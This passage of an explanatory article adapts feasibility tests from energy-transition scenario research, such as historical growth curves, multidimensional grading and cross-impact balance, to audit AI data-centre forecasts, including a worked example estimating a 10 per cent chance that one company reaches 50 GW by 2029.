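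They then fitted the same curve to six low-carbon power technologies in eight scenarios from one model. Nearly all grew more slowly than the historical pattern suggests. In the scenarios, for example, nuclear power took over 85 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size, compared with 19 years in the past. A second model gave broadly similar results. The gap shrinks if the comparison includes only past power stations, and eight technologies is a small sample. Growth in the scenarios may have been slower because modellers set limits on it that were too strict.

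The method works only once growth has started to slow, because K is a guess until then. Wilson and colleagues left solar power out of the historical record for this reason, and an auditor can't yet use the method on AI data centres for the same reason.

*A critical review of global decarbonization scenarios* (Loftus, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) used two tests to compare 17 scenarios with history. All 17 needed unprecedented improvements in energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. Only three needed to build power stations much faster than in the past, and those three had ruled out nuclear power and carbon capture in advance. They called for 20,000 to 30,000 GW of generating capacity by 2030 and a building rate 1.4 to 15 times the historical one, according to details quoted in the climate magazine Grist. The share of scenarios that fail could therefore be 18 or 100 per cent,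 depending on the test.

### What solar power did to the forecasts

Solar power is the best-known reason to distrust historical ceilings. According to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, the IEA predicted growth of 16 to 32 per cent a year between 1998 and 2010, but the average was 38 per cent. Over 12 years, the predicted rates compound to between 6-fold and 28-fold growth, and the actual rate to 48-fold. Even Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, forecast too little growth. PIK's *Importance of solar energy underestimated by a factor of three* (2017) reports an estimate that solar could supply 30 to 50 per cent of the world's power in 2050, about three times as much as in earlier projections.

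Solar's growth has since slowed. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) puts installed capacity at about 2,800 GW. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA expects yearly additions to dip slightly and then approach 700 GW in 2030. Total capacity would then be about 5,800 GW, which implies growth of roughly 16 per cent a year. A forecast that assumed continued growth of 38 per cent a year would be much too high. Solar would supply less than a third of the 20,000 GW in the least demanding of the three outlying scenarios, so Loftus and colleagues were probably right to single them out.

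*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) reviews eight studies that compare scenarios with history. Four support the worry that growth in the scenarios is too fast, two reject it and two have mixed results. One of the four, *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis*, finds that coal disappears somewhat faster in the scenarios than past trends suggest.

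Critics of historical comparison say it may not explain why past growth was fast or slow, and that new policies and falling costs will make the future different. Jewell and Cherp reply that policies and falling costs also drove past growth, while vested interests and physical limits held it back. Anyone who expects faster growth should explain why those forces will combine differently this time.

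### Grades and storylines

*A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) grades scenarios instead of passing or failing them. It sets thresholds for low, medium and high concern on 24 indicators covering geophysical, technological, economic, social and institutional obstacles. For example, concern is medium if solar's share of electricity rises by 10 percentage points in a decade, and high if it rises by 20. For nuclear plants, which are harder to scale up, the thresholds are 5 and 10 points.

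Brutschin and colleagues applied the thresholds to 90 pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. The pathways raised few concerns about technology and got their worst grades on the institutional test, which compares the speed of emissions cuts in each region with the quality of its government. Brutschin and colleagues don't say what share of the pathways is infeasible, and they provide an online tool for trying other thresholds.

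They combine the grades using a geometric mean, which would be a poor choice for AI hardware. If low concern scores 1 and high concern scores 3, four low grades and one high grade have a geometric mean of 1.25, close to "low". But a data centre can't run without power, even if it has chips, money and workers. An AI auditor should therefore use the worst grade for an essential input, not an average.

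Jewell and Cherp propose another approach, called a feasibility space. The researcher defines the change to be tested, finds similar past cases, measures them on a common scale, plots them and sees where the new case falls. In one study of how fast coal, oil and gas use declined in electricity systems, the plot had zones for changes with many precedents, few precedents and none, and a separate zone for changes driven by crises. The researchers left out very small countries and declines caused by war or economic collapse. Someone auditing an AI scenario must similarly decide whether to count wartime factories as precedents.

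Storylines need a different check because many of their claims have no numbers. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) uses cross-impact balance analysis, in which experts score how strongly each development encourages or discourages each of the others. Analysts then use the scores to check whether the developments in a story support one another.

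Suppose an AI scenario combines flat revenue, easy lending and a construction boom. Experts might score the effect of flat revenue as −2 for easy lending and +2 for tight lending, and the effect of the boom as +1 for easy lending and −1 for tight lending. Easy lending then totals −1 and tight lending +1. Tight lending is therefore more likely under these scores, and the scenario needs another reason for lending to be easy.

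Schweizer and Kriegler applied the method to the four main storylines in a widely used IPCC report and found that their consistency varied widely. The report also had too few storylines with very high carbon emissions. Describing an earlier version of the work in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer notes that these high-carbon futures were perfectly consistent. Checking only existing storylines would have missed them.

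### Eight steps for an AI scenario

An auditor can combine these methods with the physical and financial tests for AI scenarios.

1. List every claim that has a date and an amount, and define its terms so that a stranger could score it.
2. Fill in the unstated quantities with ranges. A useful convention is an 80 per cent range, with a one-in-ten chance that the true value is below it and a one-in-ten chance that it is above.
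3. Close the stock-and-flow ledger, including replacements for old chips.
4. Compare the results with supply limits and historical maxima, choosing the comparisons before doing the arithmetic.
5. State the efficiency residual, and say whether better software could replace any missing hardware.
6. Carry the ranges through the calculation instead of multiplying best guesses.
7. Grade each input, give an overall verdict and list the conditions that would rescue the story.
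8. Record the verdict, its probability and the date for scoring it.

### Worked example: 50 gigawatts by the end of 2029

An invented claim serves as an example here: "one company runs 50 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2029." This audit takes 50 GW as whole-site peak power and counts both rented and owned sites, as long as the chips are operating. If 50 GW were instead the chips' rated power, the sites would need about 125 GW at peak. If it were average draw, they would need about 71 GW.

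**Ranges and ledger.** Gartner's electricity forecasts imply roughly 40 GW of operating AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2026. In the low case, builders add 20 GW a year, AI's likely share of the lowest forecast for 2027, and the total reaches 100 GW at the end of 2029. In the high case, they add 36 GW in 2027 and then 1.8 times the previous year's addition each year, so the total reaches about 260 GW by the same date. The largest company's share might be 10 to 25 per cent. Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* gives the leading developer a fifth of the world's AI computing in 2027.

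If the company starts with a tenth to a fifth of the 40 GW, it has 4 to 8 GW and must add 42 to 46 GW in three years. If chips last four years, it must also replace most of its existing ones, so it needs 47 to 49 GW of new chips in total.

The next table compares these needs with the supply the whole AI industry might get from 2027 to 2029. A company's need is a low concern if it is at most a fifth of that supply, because the largest companies already have about that share. A need of up to two-fifths is a medium concern, and anything higher is a high concern.

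| Input | Company's need | Supply for AI | Share | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in years of EUV tool time | 165–170 | about 700 | 24% | Medium |
| Sites with power | 42–46 GW | 84–108 GW | 39–55% | Medium to high |
| Money | $1.5–2.3 trillion | about $4.5 trillion | 33–51% | Medium to high |

The chip row assumes that AI gets half the output of the world's EUV tools. The site row assumes that builders maintain the likely 2027 pace of 35 to 45 GW a year for all data centres, and that AI gets four-fifths of that capacity. Long waits for grid connections and turbines make a faster pace difficult before 2030. The money row uses costs of $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt and the Reuters Breakingviews estimate of available funds.

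The finished sites would also have to earn about $0.9 trillion to $1.25 trillion a year to pass the payback test. Anthropic could reach that level by the end of 2029 if its revenue grew 2.1- to 2.4-fold a year. That is far slower than its average growth since the start of 2025 and about the same as its pace from July to October 2026, but Anthropic would have to sustain that rate for three more years.

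**Historical maxima.** The company's capacity has to grow 1.8- to 2.3-fold a year. The record for the largest AI site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, and US aircraft output doubled every year for four years during the Second World War. The growth rate therefore has precedents, but neither involved one company adding 40 GW.

**Efficiency residual.** If a scenario needs only the AI that 50 GW could support, and not the 50 GW itself, better software might make up for the missing power. With half the hardware, the yearly improvement factor for software would have to be 1.26 times as large for three years. A scenario that already assumed sixfold yearly progress would now need 7.6-fold, which is within the central estimates.

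**Uncertainty.** The company's capacity is the world total multiplied by its share. The middle of each range, measured by ratios, is 161 GW and 15.8 per cent, which gives about 25 GW. Let R be the top of a range divided by the bottom. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the range for the product follows from

ln R = √((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)²)

With R₁ at 2.6 and R₂ at 2.5, R is about 3.8, so the 80 per cent range for the company runs from 13 to 49 GW. The chance of reaching 50 GW is about 10 per cent. Multiplying the two low values together and the two high values together would give a range of 10 to 65 GW. This makes the claim look more likely than it is, because the chance that both quantities are above the top of their ranges is only 1 per cent.

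**Verdict.** The claim is unlikely, with a probability of about 10 per cent, and the main concern is finding enough sites with power. Several changes would rescue it:

- **A later date.** Starting from 25 GW and growing 1.3- to 1.8-fold a year, the company would reach 50 GW in 2031 or 2032.
- **Faster building.** In the high case for world capacity, the company would need only about a fifth of the industry's new sites.
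- **A larger share.** A merger or national project could give one organisation the 31 per cent it needs of a 161 GW total.

The first two have little time to show results before 2030. A conventional data hall with power already secured takes about 34.5 months from permits to opening, so the company would have to start its last halls by February 2027. Building the electrical and mechanical systems in factories could move that deadline to October.

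**Record.** The auditor should write down the definitions, the ranges and the 10 per cent probability, then score the claim in January 2030. To grow steadily, the company would need 9 to 15 GW at the end of 2027 and 22 to 27 GW a year later. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The auditor would score 0.01 if the company fell short and 0.81 if it succeeded. Answering 50 per cent to everything would always score 0.25.

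### Where the procedure can go wrong

The result of an audit can depend on which past cases the auditor chooses for comparison. Figures from Loftus and colleagues imply that the world has historically built about 1.5 to 3.6 GW of generating capacity a year for each trillion dollars of output. That is roughly 180 to 430 GW a year for today's world economy, so the company's 14 to 15 GW looks easy by this measure, but it looks extreme compared with other companies' data centres. The second comparison is better here because the company must compete with others for sites, chips and loans. But Jewell and Cherp point out that closer matches leave fewer cases to learn from. The auditor should report both results and explain why one deserves more weight.

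Errors can also be correlated. If cheap new power raised both world capacity and the largest company's share, with a correlation of 0.5, the probability in the worked example would rise from 10 to 14 per cent. If growth instead brought in competitors and reduced that company's share, a correlation of −0.5 would lower the probability to 3 per cent. Forecasts that reuse the same data, as RAND's and EPRI's power projections do, also make a range look better supported than it is.

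Ranges are often too narrow. Schweizer cites a finding that long-term forecasts of US energy demand were on average nearly 75 per cent too high. Global forecasts have done better. pv magazine describes a study that found the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 largely accurate on total energy demand, though they underestimated solar. Widening both ranges in the example by half, on a logarithmic scale, would raise the probability to 19 per cent. A detailed list of obstacles doesn't necessarily protect against overconfidence. Jewell and Cherp warn that extra detail can make a storyline seem more realistic without making it more likely.

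Old ratios can also make an audit wrong. According to pv magazine Australia's *solar still largely underestimated* (2021), models used by the IPCC underestimated solar partly because their cost assumptions were too high. Prices for AI hardware change even faster. Bernstein cut its figure for the cost per gigawatt by 17 per cent within four months. Auditors should therefore date each ratio and repeat the calculation when a newer figure appears.

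Choosing which claims to audit can introduce bias even if every calculation is right. Someone who doubts fast AI progress may test only the boldest scenarios, while an enthusiast may test only failed objections. Jewell and Cherp describe a related problem in climate research, where scenario writers who work closely with policymakers have reasons not to ask whether the policymakers' targets are feasible. AI forecasters who sell data to investors may face similar pressure.

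One remedy is to choose the scenarios by a rule, such as taking every widely read AI scenario published in a given year, and to set the thresholds before starting. The sample should include sceptical forecasts, such as Jigar Shah's 50 GW ceiling. It has a date and an amount, so an auditor can put it through the same eight steps as a scenario about a 50 GW company.
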